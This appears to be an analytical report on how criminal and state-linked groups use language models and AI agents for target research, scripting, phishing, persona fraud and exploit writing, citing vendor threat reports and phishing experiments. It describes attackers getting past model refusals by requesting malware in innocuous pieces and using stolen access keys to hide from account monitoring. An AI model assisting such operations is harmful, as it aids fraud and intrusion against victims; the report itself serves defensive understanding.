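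Providers see nothing when a group runs its own model. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes UNC6508, a Chinese-linked group. Google suspects it of running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, inside cloud systems it had broken into, at the victims' expense.

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told the same outlet that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". This is an assumption, not a count, but if it is roughly right, a group's absence from the providers' reports is weak evidence that it doesn't use a model for research.

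### What a model adds to a search engine

A model probably gives attackers little help in finding a single public fact. They could already look up a radar system or a list of think tanks, and Microsoft compared Salmon Typhoon's queries to web searches, which suggests that the group was doing much the same thing with a new tool.

An organisation chart often isn't on any single public page, so someone has to collect names and job titles from company websites, press releases and professional profiles, then work out who reports to whom. A search engine only finds the pages, whereas a model can also do much of the work of combining them. Google's February report says the main advantage of models is that they quickly synthesise open-source intelligence, which lets attackers move from research to active targeting faster and on a broader scale. Its May report says such reconnaissance would previously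 have taken significant manual effort.

Neither report gives figures for how many hours an attacker saved or how many more people a group targeted as a result. The claim about speed is therefore a judgement, though a plausible one to anyone who has used a chatbot for research.

The larger effect may be on how many people attackers profile. When profiling one person takes a day, a group will reserve it for valuable victims and send everyone else a generic message. If the same work takes minutes, the group can also research a mid-level accountant. Google's remark that organisation charts let attackers go beyond bulk phishing supports this, though it doesn't show how far the change has gone.

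Attackers gain less from language models' help with reading foreign languages. APT42 uses Gemini to translate into and out of local languages, which free translation services could already do. It also asks about unfamiliar phrases and references, where a chatbot is more useful than a translation service because it can explain an allusion or how senior a job title is. Help with language matters more when attackers use this research to write fake personas and lures.

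In January 2025, Google concluded that generative AI lets threat actors "move faster and at higher volume" but does not enable disruptive change. As quoted by TechTarget, it compared the benefit for skilled actors to that of established attack toolkits and said that less skilled actors could also use AI to learn. In February 2026, it still saw no breakthrough capabilities among state-backed groups. By May, it was reporting that attackers, like everyone else, used LLMs most often for research and troubleshooting.

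Search engines have the advantage of showing where a claim comes from, whereas a model can invent an email address or a head of department. In their accounts of target research, Microsoft and Google mostly describe what the groups asked for and seldom say whether the answers were right. UNC6418 later targeted the accounts it had researched, which suggests that it had usable addresses, but Google doesn't say how many of them came from Gemini.

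The clearest published error comes from another stage. In the two-factor authentication exploit that Google described in May 2026, the code's explanatory notes included an invented, or "hallucinated", rating of the flaw's severity, which helped Google recognise the code as AI-written. The makers of PROMPTSPY, Android malware that queries Gemini, evidently expected such errors, because they included measures against invented answers in its instructions.

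How much an error matters depends on how the attacker uses the information. A wrong email address results in one bounced message, but a wrong answer about the target's computer could waste weeks of work on an exploit that doesn't work on it.

### When agents began to map targets

In all the research described so far, a person reads the model's answer and decides what to do next. Google's 2026 reports show that this is changing first in technical mapping.

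In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were increasingly interested in agents but that it had no evidence of their use in real operations. In the same report, it called APT31's work with Gemini "automated intelligence gathering", which was already close to agent use. Three months later, Google described a suspected Chinese-linked actor that had deployed agents against a Japanese technology company and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents chose their own next steps as they mapped the targets' exposed systems, with little human oversight. Google didn't say whether the actor got into either organisation.

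These dates show when Google reported such agents, not when attackers first used them, and another company may have found earlier cases.

*Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026) describes a case from the September report in which a suspected criminal actor's agents scanned for weaknesses and collected thousands of credentials in under six hours, fixing technical problems without an operator. In another case from the report, a Chinese-linked espionage group used Gemini to design a system that would do early mapping by itself, but Google disabled the assets involved before the group got past trying to build it.

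At that point Google had still not seen a fully autonomous attack on a real target. In November it reported one by Russian-speaking hackers, whose agents found weaknesses and then broke in, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026).

Agents that map a target are easier for the victim to notice than a chatbot conversation, because their traffic reaches the victim's systems. The tools in Google's November report traded stealth for speed and, as Otto reports, left noisy forensic traces. But a defender who relies on those traces may have only hours to act.

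## Scripting and routine coding

Reconnaissance often leaves an attacker with a lot of unsorted data, such as thousands of email addresses in three different formats. Sorting it by hand could take days, so attackers write scripts, small programs that automate routine jobs, just as scientists and office workers do. If the gang that robbed the furniture manufacturer uses thirty lines of code to merge the stolen customer records into one spreadsheet, that counts as scripting, whereas the program that locks the original records counts as malware.

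People write scripts to save themselves work, and malware to act against the owner of the computer it runs on. Some code could be either until someone runs it. For example, a program that emails a list of a computer's files to a fixed address produces a backup report if its author runs it on their own machine, but running it on someone else's is part of a theft.

Analysts don't apply this distinction consistently. OpenAI sorts its cases using the 2024 list with added categories, such as post-compromise activity. OpenAI's *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025), which covers accounts linked to two Chinese groups, lists under scripting the code for running a fleet of Android phones that operated social media accounts. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) is subtitled "Phishing and scripting support", but scripting is not among the five categories OpenAI lists for it. A count of cases labeled as scripting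 would therefore include the first case and omit the second.

### Why all five groups asked for it

Scripting was the only label that Microsoft gave to all five groups in 2024. The requests themselves explain why.

| Group | What Microsoft recorded | Who else might ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forest Blizzard | Handling files, selecting data, matching patterns in text, running tasks in parallel | A researcher cleaning survey data |
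| Emerald Sleet | Finding certain user events on a system, troubleshooting web technologies | An administrator reviewing logs |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Code for apps and websites, web scraping (collecting text from web pages automatically), tasks that run at sign-in, sending information by email | A small company's web developer |
| Charcoal Typhoon | Writing and refining scripts | Almost any programmer |
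| Salmon Typhoon | Finding and fixing coding errors | Anyone whose program has crashed |

Breaking into computers is largely software work, so attackers have the same routine tasks as other programmers. All five groups wanted help with code, but that is weak evidence about their methods and doesn't show that they relied on the help. Microsoft thought Forest Blizzard was exploring a new technology, and described Charcoal Typhoon's use as "limited exploration".

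Crimson Sandstorm's requests are the hardest to call routine. Microsoft mentions that earlier researchers had found custom malware from this group that received its instructions by email. Administrators also write code that runs tasks at sign-in or emails them information from a machine, but an analyst who knew about the earlier malware could reasonably have suspected that some of the group's snippets were meant for malware.

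### The dual-use argument

A dual-use technology serves both harmless and harmful ends. Applied to routine coding, the argument for answering most requests goes like this:

1. Most of the coding requests that attackers make are harmless when read one at a time.
2. A model that refused them would also have to refuse the ordinary programmers who ask for the same things.
3. Attackers would lose little, because they can get such code elsewhere.
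4. Providers should therefore answer, and look for attackers in the context of a request, the history of the account and patterns across many requests.

OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, places a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests, such as modifying code or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging isolated exchanges, so that it can stop attackers without disrupting everyday users.

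Most of the requests look harmless on their own, but some are recognizably malicious. The model refused Salmon Typhoon's requests for code that appeared malicious. Microsoft didn't say how many of these requests there were, whether the model answered any similar ones, or whether the group got its code some other way. The case shows that a model could refuse such requests, but not how reliably it did so.

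In a case from October 2025, a Russian-speaking operator with several ChatGPT accounts wanted to build malware. The model refused the direct requests, including one for a program that records a victim's keystrokes, but it supplied separate pieces of code that could have innocent uses. OpenAI thinks the operator probably assembled them elsewhere. Attackers' requests may therefore look harmless partly because models refuse the openly malicious ones. OpenAI's description of the pieces as "not inherently malicious" seems generous, since they included code for reading the passwords saved in a browser, which few programmers ever need.

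Refusing to help with text matching would make a coding assistant close to useless to ordinary users and would stop hardly any attackers. By contrast, one of the actors in the June 2025 case wanted a script to try many combinations of usernames and passwords against servers, which is of little use to anyone except security testers and intruders. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model refused, and it gives no figures for how often refusals affect legitimate programmers. The size of that burden is therefore a guess, though it is safe to guess that refusing truly routine requests would be a large one.

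Models can also give a partial answer. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a user, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT for the concept of a system to monitor "key persons" on social media. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it. Withholding those ideas would not have affected an ordinary user with a storage problem, but the storage advice may have been of some use to a surveillance project.

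The claim that attackers would lose little is the weakest part of the argument. In its 2025 cases, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given attackers capabilities they couldn't have got from public sources. But a script that someone could have written in an afternoon still saves the attacker an afternoon, even if it isn't a novel capability. Attackers can easily change models, which does support the claim. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), the groups that OpenAI caught typically planned with ChatGPT and then used other models to carry out the plans.

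Context exposed malicious use in the cases that OpenAI published, though these include only the ones it caught. The evidence was of a kind that no filter could have found in the text of a coding request. Someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from an email address used to register one of the ChatGPT accounts. The Russian-speaking operator's accounts could be traced to criminal groups because their users posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel. A third set of accounts, whose users wrote in Korean, overlapped with activity that the security company Trellix had tied to phishing against diplomatic missions in South Korea.

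The Korean-language accounts also show why one account's history may not be enough to reveal misuse. Each account seems to have stuck to one kind of job, such as setting up one type of server or converting browser extensions, so its work could have passed for an ordinary developer's project. OpenAI saw that many of the accounts were active in the same narrow periods, a pattern visible only across accounts.

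An attacker who spreads the work over several models leaves each company with only part of the history, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier predicted a worse problem, that attackers would run their models locally within a year. Some now seem to do so, but others still use the big providers' models, sometimes with access stolen from paying customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who worked for a month entirely on stolen access keys. Such activity appears to come from the key's legitimate owner, as Anthropic points out, and most of the account history then belongs to somebody innocent.

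The conclusion still seems right for routine code, mainly because nobody can identify a spy from a question about sorting files. It is much less convincing for requests involving password-guessing scripts or browser credentials, because refusing them would inconvenience few people.

### From snippets to whole tools

In 2024 the groups asked for code snippets and had to fit them into something larger themselves. This was still largely true in 2025. The Chinese-language operators in OpenAI's "Phishing and scripting support" case wanted snippets and checklists for routine tasks, and OpenAI thought the benefits included "faster glue code", short pieces of code that connect existing programs. Across its cases that year, OpenAI found that attackers were adding AI to their existing workflows instead of designing new ones around it.

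One actor in the June 2025 case was already researching how to have a model run a security test in steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Coding agents have since made this approach common, and most of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had misused a coding agent.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of its cyber cases, attackers used AI to carry out or coordinate the work as well as to answer questions. These cases show what some attackers can now do, but Anthropic selected them because they were notable and says they aren't typical misuse.

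One case is a pipeline for stolen credentials. Anthropic suspects that its French-speaking operator was an affiliate of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it unless the victim pays. The operator used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million different Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside by mistake. The pipeline checked these credentials and sorted them into more than 100 types as they came in. This pipeline and a second one for stolen developer credentials supplied the logins for most of the confirmed break-ins that Anthropic associates with the operator.

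Nearly all of the pipeline's tasks are scripting: fetching files, searching text, sorting results and sending notifications. A software company might build much the same system to check its own apps for leaked keys, so it is hard to tell from the pipeline's appearance whether it is routine scripting or malicious code. It isn't malware, because nothing in it needs to run on a victim's computer, but it helped the break-ins more than many pieces of malware would have.

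Anthropic doesn't say how much of the pipeline Claude wrote. It presents the wider group of cases as an example of AI improving attackers' capabilities. But people searched published software for leaked keys before coding agents existed, and a competent programmer could have built such a pipeline without one. The case is good evidence that one operator now works at this scale, but weaker evidence that the model made it possible.

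The link to AI is clearer in the case of the hacker with the stolen keys, who targeted European political parties and related organisations. The hacker built a search engine for stolen personal data, loaded it with tens of millions of rows, including national health identifiers, and published it so that anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. It had features of a professional product, including automated tests and result ranking. Anthropic calls it one of the clearest cases it has seen of "AI-assisted software engineering" in a mass attack on privacy, and says one person created the whole platform.

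OpenAI's more recent publications contain much less about code. Its June 2026 report describes the operators of a Chinese propaganda campaign asking for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social media platforms. The operators also had ChatGPT itself pull usernames out of text, strip links and format the results for a spreadsheet, which in 2024 would have been a typical reason to ask for a script. Attackers may no longer need code for small jobs like these, in which case an analyst looking for scripts would find none.

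OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published in July, describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for fake personas, translation and office administration, including records of its workers' debts and fines, but mentions no programming. OpenAI's October report concerned Russian and Iranian propaganda, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). These reports don't show that attackers have stopped asking ChatGPT for code, since their subjects probably reflect which investigations OpenAI chose to publish.

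### Where the help matters most

The most common benefit is saved time, particularly when something breaks. OpenAI mentions shorter cycles for routine code and "quicker adjustments when something failed". It gives no figures, but a model could plausibly save a lot of time in debugging, because it can find in seconds an error that might take a programmer a day.

Models also help attackers work in programming languages and on systems they don't know well. The Korean-language operators asked about Windows servers, Mac software, and Chrome and Safari extensions, and the actors in the June 2025 case wanted help with web apps, Android apps and two other programming languages. OpenAI doesn't say which of these were new to them, but someone who can already program gains a lot from a tool that translates a familiar idea into an unfamiliar language.

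A language model's help doesn't replace an attacker's own judgement. The Chinese-language operators discussed fine points of encrypting their malware's traffic, then protected it with a simple key that never changed. OpenAI took this as a sign that they were technically competent but unsophisticated. A coding agent in 2026 might well catch that mistake if its user asked for a review.

The largest gain is in work that once needed a hired developer. OpenAI's 2025 findings and Anthropic's 2026 findings on this agree more than they seem to. OpenAI saw only incremental efficiency, while Anthropic says AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored groups and individuals. But Anthropic also found that none of its cases depended on an entirely new technique, and argues that AI changed the cost instead. Saving an hour on every program an operation needs could let one person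 do the work of a small team, even though the same saving on a single script is minor. By 2026, the models could also write much more of each program.

Both companies are judging their own products, and neither has the comparison needed to measure uplift. But a criminal who hires a developer also has to find one, pay them and trust them not to talk to the police. A criminal who uses a model avoids all of that but leaves a record of the work with the provider.

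## Social engineering and translation

Social engineering means deceiving people into giving an attacker money, information or access. Much of the work is writing, which language models do well. Attackers now use them for at least five tasks.

| Job | How the gang attacking the furniture manufacturer might use a model |
| --- | --- |
| Translating | To put an email into the clerk's language |
| Drafting | To write the message that comes with the false invoice |
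| Tailoring | To mention a supplier and an order that the clerk knows |
| Keeping up a conversation | To answer the clerk's questions over several days |
| Sustaining a false identity | To pose as the supplier's accounts manager for months |

A model can translate or draft an email in seconds, but an attacker may have to maintain a false identity for months. Doing so usually involves all the other social engineering tasks, including these two.

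When a victim wants to see a face or hear a voice, the attacker needs an image generator, face-swapping software or a voice changer in addition to a language model. Many reports count all of these as "AI", though they are different technologies.

### The 2024 cases

In Microsoft's three social engineering cases from 2024, the groups used language models to draft or translate text. Emerald Sleet's drafts were probably for spear phishing (phishing aimed at particular people) against experts on its region. One of Crimson Sandstorm's emails posed as a message from an international development agency, and another tried to draw prominent feminists to a website about feminism that the group had built. Charcoal Typhoon asked for help with translation and communication. Microsoft didn't say whether any group sent its messages or whether they deceived anyone.

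Emerald Sleet could deceive people without a language model. Greg Schlomer, a Microsoft analyst, said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI as Tradecraft* (2026) that the group had used much the same approach for nearly a decade. When it asks experts for their views, the attack depends almost entirely on the writing, so help with language could matter more than it would to a group that only needs its target to click once.

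### How Jasper Sleet gets hired and keeps the job

Microsoft's March 2026 description of Jasper Sleet is the fullest published account of a false identity. Jasper Sleet is Microsoft's name for North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs while posing as other people. The workers earn salaries and get legitimate access to their employers' systems, which they can misuse. Schlomer puts their number in the thousands and describes a decentralised operation whose cells choose their own tools.

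Jasper Sleet has used AI services even before it has a job to apply for, to produce lists of names that suit a particular culture and matching email address formats. It also uses them to extract the required skills from advertisements for software and IT jobs, so that it can fit an identity to the vacancy. It then uses language models to help with the CV, cover letter and professional profile.

Jasper Sleet used other software for pictures and interviews. It used the Faceswap application to put its workers' faces into stolen identity documents and to make polished portraits for CVs. Microsoft found slightly altered versions of the same portrait on the CVs of supposedly different people. In interviews, workers used voice-changing software to hide their accents.

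Once hired, the worker also uses the language model to translate messages and documentation, draft replies to colleagues, answer technical questions and write pieces of code. The model helps the worker keep the same tone across email and chat, which is harder for someone who holds several jobs under several names.

The employer may therefore get competent work from someone other than the person it thinks it hired. Most of the requests could come from any job-seeker or employee, and The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast points out that these workers don't need to bypass a model's safeguards, because they use it as its developers intended. As with routine code, a provider would need the account's wider history, such as applications under ten names, to notice anything wrong.

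According to the podcast, workers could once expand the scheme only as fast as they could build believable personas, and AI has removed that limit. This is plausible, but Microsoft gives no figures for applications or jobs before and after workers began using AI. Microsoft has disrupted thousands of accounts linked to the scheme, which shows how large it is but not how much of it depends on AI. The workers also rely on people in the United States to run "laptop farms", where employers' computers are kept so that the workers appear to be in the country, and a language model can't do that job.

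### When translation is social engineering

The 2024 list puts translation under social engineering, which fits some cases much better than others. Salmon Typhoon translated technical papers, presumably to read them itself, so the translation deceived nobody. A Jasper Sleet worker, by contrast, commits a fraud that lasts as long as the job. When the worker has a model polish an email about a late project, the email is a small part of that fraud because the colleague who reads it is wrong about who wrote it, even if every sentence is true.

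A scammer who translates a victim's reply in order to answer it is plainly still engaged in social engineering, even though only the scammer reads the translation. Separating these cases by whether the attacker or the victim reads the translation therefore fails for incoming messages.

A better test is whether the translation is part of an exchange with someone the attacker is deceiving. This includes the scammer's incoming messages and excludes the papers Salmon Typhoon translated. Jasper Sleet's translation of an employer's documentation is a borderline case, because only the worker reads the result but needs it to maintain the false identity. Microsoft's 2026 scheme classifies it under persistence, which seems reasonable.

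A model provider that sees only a paragraph to translate often can't apply this test. Analysts who count all translation as social engineering will overstate how much deception they have found, but those who count it only when the text itself is deceptive will miss most of what Jasper Sleet does after its workers are hired.

### Experiments on phishing emails

Researchers can measure a model's effect on phishing more directly than on most other stages. They send different emails to different people and compare click rates, the share of recipients who follow the link.

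Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, and his colleagues ran two early trials. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested emails on 112 people. GPT wrote some, and human experts wrote others using psychological persuasion techniques. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested a tool on 101 people, researching each target and writing them a personalized email. A journal published the same trial in June 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, so the 54% click rate in that paper comes from the 2024 study.

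Reuters (2025) worked with Heiding to send chatbot-written emails to 108 older volunteers in the US. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), the largest later study of this kind, tested 7,741 employees of a German university.

| Trial | People | Generic or control emails | AI-written emails | Emails by human experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
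| Heiding, 2023 | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding, 2024 | 101 | 12% | 54% (personalised) | 54% (personalised) |
| Reuters, 2025 | 108 | None | About 11% | None |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | 7,741 | 3.7% (AI), 4.1% (human) | 10.0% (personalised) | 24.2% (personalised) |

Heiding's two trials suggest that AI caught up with human experts in a year, but the four groups in the 2024 trial averaged only about 25 people each. With groups that small, the trial could easily have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points between the AI and the experts. It is much better evidence that personalized emails beat arbitrary ones than that the AI matched the experts.

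The Reuters trial shows that emails written by ordinary chatbots can fool people, but not that AI made the emails more effective. It had no comparison group, and the reporters picked the nine most convincing emails from several dozen. Reuters mentions a 5.8% success rate in tests that clients of the security company Proofpoint ran on their own staff, but those tests involved different people and different emails.

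### What the German experiment measured

Czybik and colleagues began with the employees' email addresses. For the 4,010 people whose addresses led to public information, a program searched the web. Small language models running on the researchers' own hardware then summarised the results and wrote each person an email. A phishing researcher also wrote to 100 randomly chosen people from this group, with five minutes to read about each and two minutes to write. Everyone else got a generic email.

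The paper says that personalisation by LLM "almost triples" the click rate. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, gives a factor of 2.4, which matches the comparison with the human-written generic email.

Both figures probably overstate the effect of personalisation, because most people who received generic emails had no public information online, while everyone who received a personal one did. The researchers also sent generic emails to six groups of about 100 people who did have public information. Click rates in these groups ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%, with a simple average of just under 6%. Compared with that average, people who received personal emails clicked about 1.7 times as often. Some of the remaining difference may be due to the subject of the emails, since the personal ones were mostly about topics such as conferences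 and collaborations, while the generic ones were about a password reset and a staff survey.

The human expert did far better than the models given the same information, which conflicts with Heiding's 2024 result. The most likely explanation is that the models were small. In the researchers' brief trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles, and the models available in late 2026 are more capable than that. The university had also warned its staff to expect phishing tests, which probably lowered all the click rates.

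The models' main advantage was cost. Each personalized email cost about three cents, or roughly 30 cents per click. The expert spent almost 12 hours on 100 emails and got 24 clicks, which is about half an hour of skilled work per click. A criminal who wants a particular director's password might still write the email by hand, but one who would accept any employee's password has little reason to.

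More information about a target didn't make the emails more effective. About 12% of people with little or moderate public information clicked on their personalized email, but only about 6% of those with the most did, barely more than the share of that group who clicked on generic emails. The researchers found that emails based on long profiles strayed further from the facts in those profiles. People with a large public presence may also be more used to unsolicited approaches.

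For *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write phishing emails for 180 US workers, who knew that the emails were simulations. When an email mentioned only the workplace, participants said they would open the link 31.9% of the time. This rose to 43.0% when the model also had their name, job and duties, plus a colleague's name and a shared project. These are stated intentions, and people may behave differently in a busy inbox. The participants' explanations are more informative. Accurate details made a message believable, but a wrong one could make it unconvincing, as when an email told someone who never writes lesson plans to bring theirs.

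### Conversations that last for days

Some frauds, such as romance-baiting scams, need the victim's trust for weeks. A stranger befriends the victim online and eventually recommends a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of whom had been trafficked. At one site in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims or built their trust, mostly by text message.

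The researchers asked 34 of these insiders about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They routinely used it to translate, polish a draft's tone, and write replies from the chat history. Three former forced labourers gave Reuters similar accounts. The insiders knew of no operation that had automated the whole scam, and said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for access to a model. That may no longer be true, since models have become cheaper. Senior staff took over when it was time to get the money, because managers didn't want to risk losing a victim after weeks of preparation.

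Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a model could build trust on its own. For seven days, 22 volunteers each exchanged messages with a person and a language model, both presented as human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% of volunteers and the human partners 18%, a difference of about six people. Volunteers also reported trusting the model more and sent it most of their messages.

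That is a striking result for models from 2024 and early 2025, but the comparison favoured the model in some ways. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers. The model recommended a productivity app while the humans recommended a puzzle game, and some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app. The experiment supports the claim that a model can keep up a warm conversation for a week without most people realising what it is. It is much weaker evidence of how many would send money, because the volunteers were only asked to install a free app.

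### A phishing campaign in the field

In March 2026 the security company Huntress described a campaign that had reached more than 340 organisations, including law firms and construction companies, in five countries. The emails led victims to enter a code on Microsoft's genuine sign-in page, which gave the attackers access to their accounts. Huntress found no two emails alike, though many posed as invitations to bid for construction work or as documents to sign.

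Huntress inferred from this variety that the attackers were using automation or AI. The variety alone was weak evidence of AI, because a simple program can also fill a template with different names. Days later, Huntress linked the campaign to EvilTokens, a paid phishing service whose sellers advertised AI features for tailoring emails to victims. Microsoft also concluded that generative AI had produced targeted emails for the campaign. Together, this makes a fairly good case for AI use, though the advertisement doesn't show how many customers used those features.

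It is harder to tell whether the AI-written emails worked better. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, says Microsoft noted much higher success rates than in earlier attacks of this kind. But the attackers had also improved their infrastructure, and a genuine Microsoft page is persuasive whatever the email says. Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* reports that such attacks rose by 1,380% between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. This figure measures how often criminals used the method, not how often it worked or what AI contributed.

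Huntress's chief executive, Kyle Hanslovan, stressed a different benefit in Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026), saying that with this much automation "you don't have to be a systems engineer" to run such an operation. He is probably right, but the whole service makes this possible, including its ready-made web pages and round-the-clock customer support, and criminals could rent phishing kits before language models existed.

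The Huntress case involved real victims, which the German experiment did not, but it lacked the experiment's comparison group. Neither shows how much more money or data attackers gain by having a model write the email.

### Why spelling mistakes no longer help

Security training used to tell employees to look for misspellings and odd grammar. This advice was useful when many attackers were writing in a language they didn't know well. A model writes fluently for anyone, so employees can now infer almost nothing about the sender from the absence of mistakes. Schlomer said of phishing emails that "all those recognizable signs are gone now".

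Readers can't reliably spot a model's style. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), recipients did no better than chance at telling GPT-4's text messages from those written by students. Some workers in the survey by Francia and colleagues distrusted stock phrases and a "mechanical" tone, but people also use chatbots to write legitimate messages, so a rule based on tone would flag a lot of ordinary email. Typing errors don't prove that a person is writing either, because the model in the romance-baiting experiment made small ones by design.

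What an email asks for and how it arrives are better signs of phishing than how well it is written. Surveyed workers gave the channel as a reason for suspicion in 58 of their 62 comments about it, for example because such a request would normally come through Microsoft Teams. About three-quarters of their comments on the requested action were also negative, especially when an email asked for passwords or account checks. An unsure employee can contact the supposed sender through a phone number or website they already know, however well the email is written.

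Employees who don't click may still fail to warn anyone. As the emails became more personal, people who rejected the link chose to report the email less often, in 28% of those responses, down from 37%, and more often just deleted it. Security teams can use one employee's report to protect the others, so the drop in reporting could matter as much as the extra clicks.

Automated filters also have trouble judging messages by their wording. Czybik and colleagues tested the German university's commercial spam filter on 3,949 emails, and it flagged one. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used content filters, which detected none of them, probably because each message looked friendly and harmless.

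Microsoft therefore advises defenders to look at behaviour, context and the infrastructure that delivers a message as well as its language. In the EvilTokens campaign, for example, the emails all differed, but three internet addresses accounted for about 84% of the suspicious sign-in activity that Huntress saw, and Huntress could block sign-ins from the hosting provider behind them. Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, was less help than usual because victims completed that step themselves on the genuine page. One of the Microsoft analysts on the podcast expects attackers to use agents to set up many different web domains, which would leave defenders with fewer patterns to find.

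To guard against workers like Jasper Sleet's, Microsoft recommends checking identities before hiring and watching for misuse of legitimate access afterwards. Its warning signs include an account that appears to move between distant places faster than anyone could travel. In a video interview, a swapped face may blur or tear when a hand passes in front of it, or look wrong when the lighting changes.

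## Vulnerability research

An attacker who can't deceive an employee may still get in through a flaw in the company's software. Software makers and security researchers look for such flaws to get them fixed. Attackers do much of the same work but keep, sell or use what they find.

The label "vulnerability research" covers at least four tasks. Suppose the gang attacking the furniture manufacturer tries to get in through the company's remote-access software.

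| Task | What the gang does | What it has afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding a published flaw | Studies a flaw that the vendor has announced | An explanation |
| Exploiting a published flaw | Writes code that uses the flaw on a test machine | An exploit that works until the company installs the fix |
| Finding an unknown flaw | Searches the software for a mistake nobody has reported | A zero-day, though perhaps one it can't use |
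| Making an unknown flaw usable | Gets an exploit for it to work reliably on the manufacturer's real systems | A way in that no existing update will close |

Each task is usually harder than the one above it, but some published flaws are very hard to exploit, and some unknown ones are easy to exploit once somebody notices them. Working from a patch, an update that fixes a flaw, falls between the second and third tasks because the attacker still has to find the flaw but gets a large hint from comparing the program before and after the update.

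Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) defines the category as using LLMs to "understand and identify potential vulnerabilities". Understanding a published flaw is the easiest of the four tasks, while identifying a vulnerability could mean finding a zero-day. The only case under the label was Emerald Sleet's questions about published flaws, which some other schemes count as reconnaissance. Readers can therefore infer very little about a group's capability from the label alone.

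### Exploits for known flaws

By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing much heavier use. APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse one published flaw after another and to check proof-of-concept exploits, which are code meant to show that a flaw can be exploited. This work covers the first two tasks.

A skilled person could study any one of these flaws by hand, but studying a great many and keeping a collection of tested exploits up to date would take a team. Google's view that such a collection would be impractical to manage without AI is plausible, but Google doesn't say how many of the exploits worked or whether APT45 used any of them on a victim.

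Exploits for known flaws keep working on unpatched systems, so a collection of them could be valuable to a group that has few zero-days. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) attributed five of the zero-days exploited in 2024 to North Korean state groups, and none of those exploited in 2025.

Google has also suggested that attackers may get more out of models by turning security patches into exploits than by hunting for zero-days. Riley (2026) explains in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that a patch gives the model a small, finite amount of material to study. The fully automated attack that Google reported in November worked from patches too.

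Two flaws in PaperCut's print management software show how quickly LLMs can be used to build working exploits. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws as zero-days in late August 2026. Within a day of the public announcement, security researchers and Huntress had used LLMs to produce working exploits. Four days after the announcement, the security company GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations. Its operators are thought to have built their exploits with LLMs. The researchers' results make this more credible because they show that LLMs could produce exploits in the time available, but they don't show that the attackers needed an LLM.

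Most exploits published after a major vulnerability announcement are much less useful. On 21 October, developers patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work and were probably AI-generated, according to Otto. Anyone can ask a model for an exploit and post the answer without testing it, so these postings are better evidence of how easy it is to generate plausible code than of what attackers can do.

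Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that researchers at VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploits and exploited flaws, had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, compared with just over 20,000 in all of 2025. Fake AI-generated exploits are now common for high-profile flaws, but the team most often rejects a posting because it contains no exploit code, only a polished description or a placeholder.

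Public exploits are also a poor guide to what the most capable criminals have. Roughly a third of the flaws that VulnCheck linked to ransomware in 2025 still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. The groups using those flaws presumably had private exploits.

### The zero-day exploit that Google attributes to AI

The two-factor authentication exploit in Google's May report used a zero-day in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems through a web browser. It worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. Several prominent criminals had been planning to use it on many victims at once. Google said it was the first zero-day exploit it had found in an attacker's possession that it believed was developed with AI.

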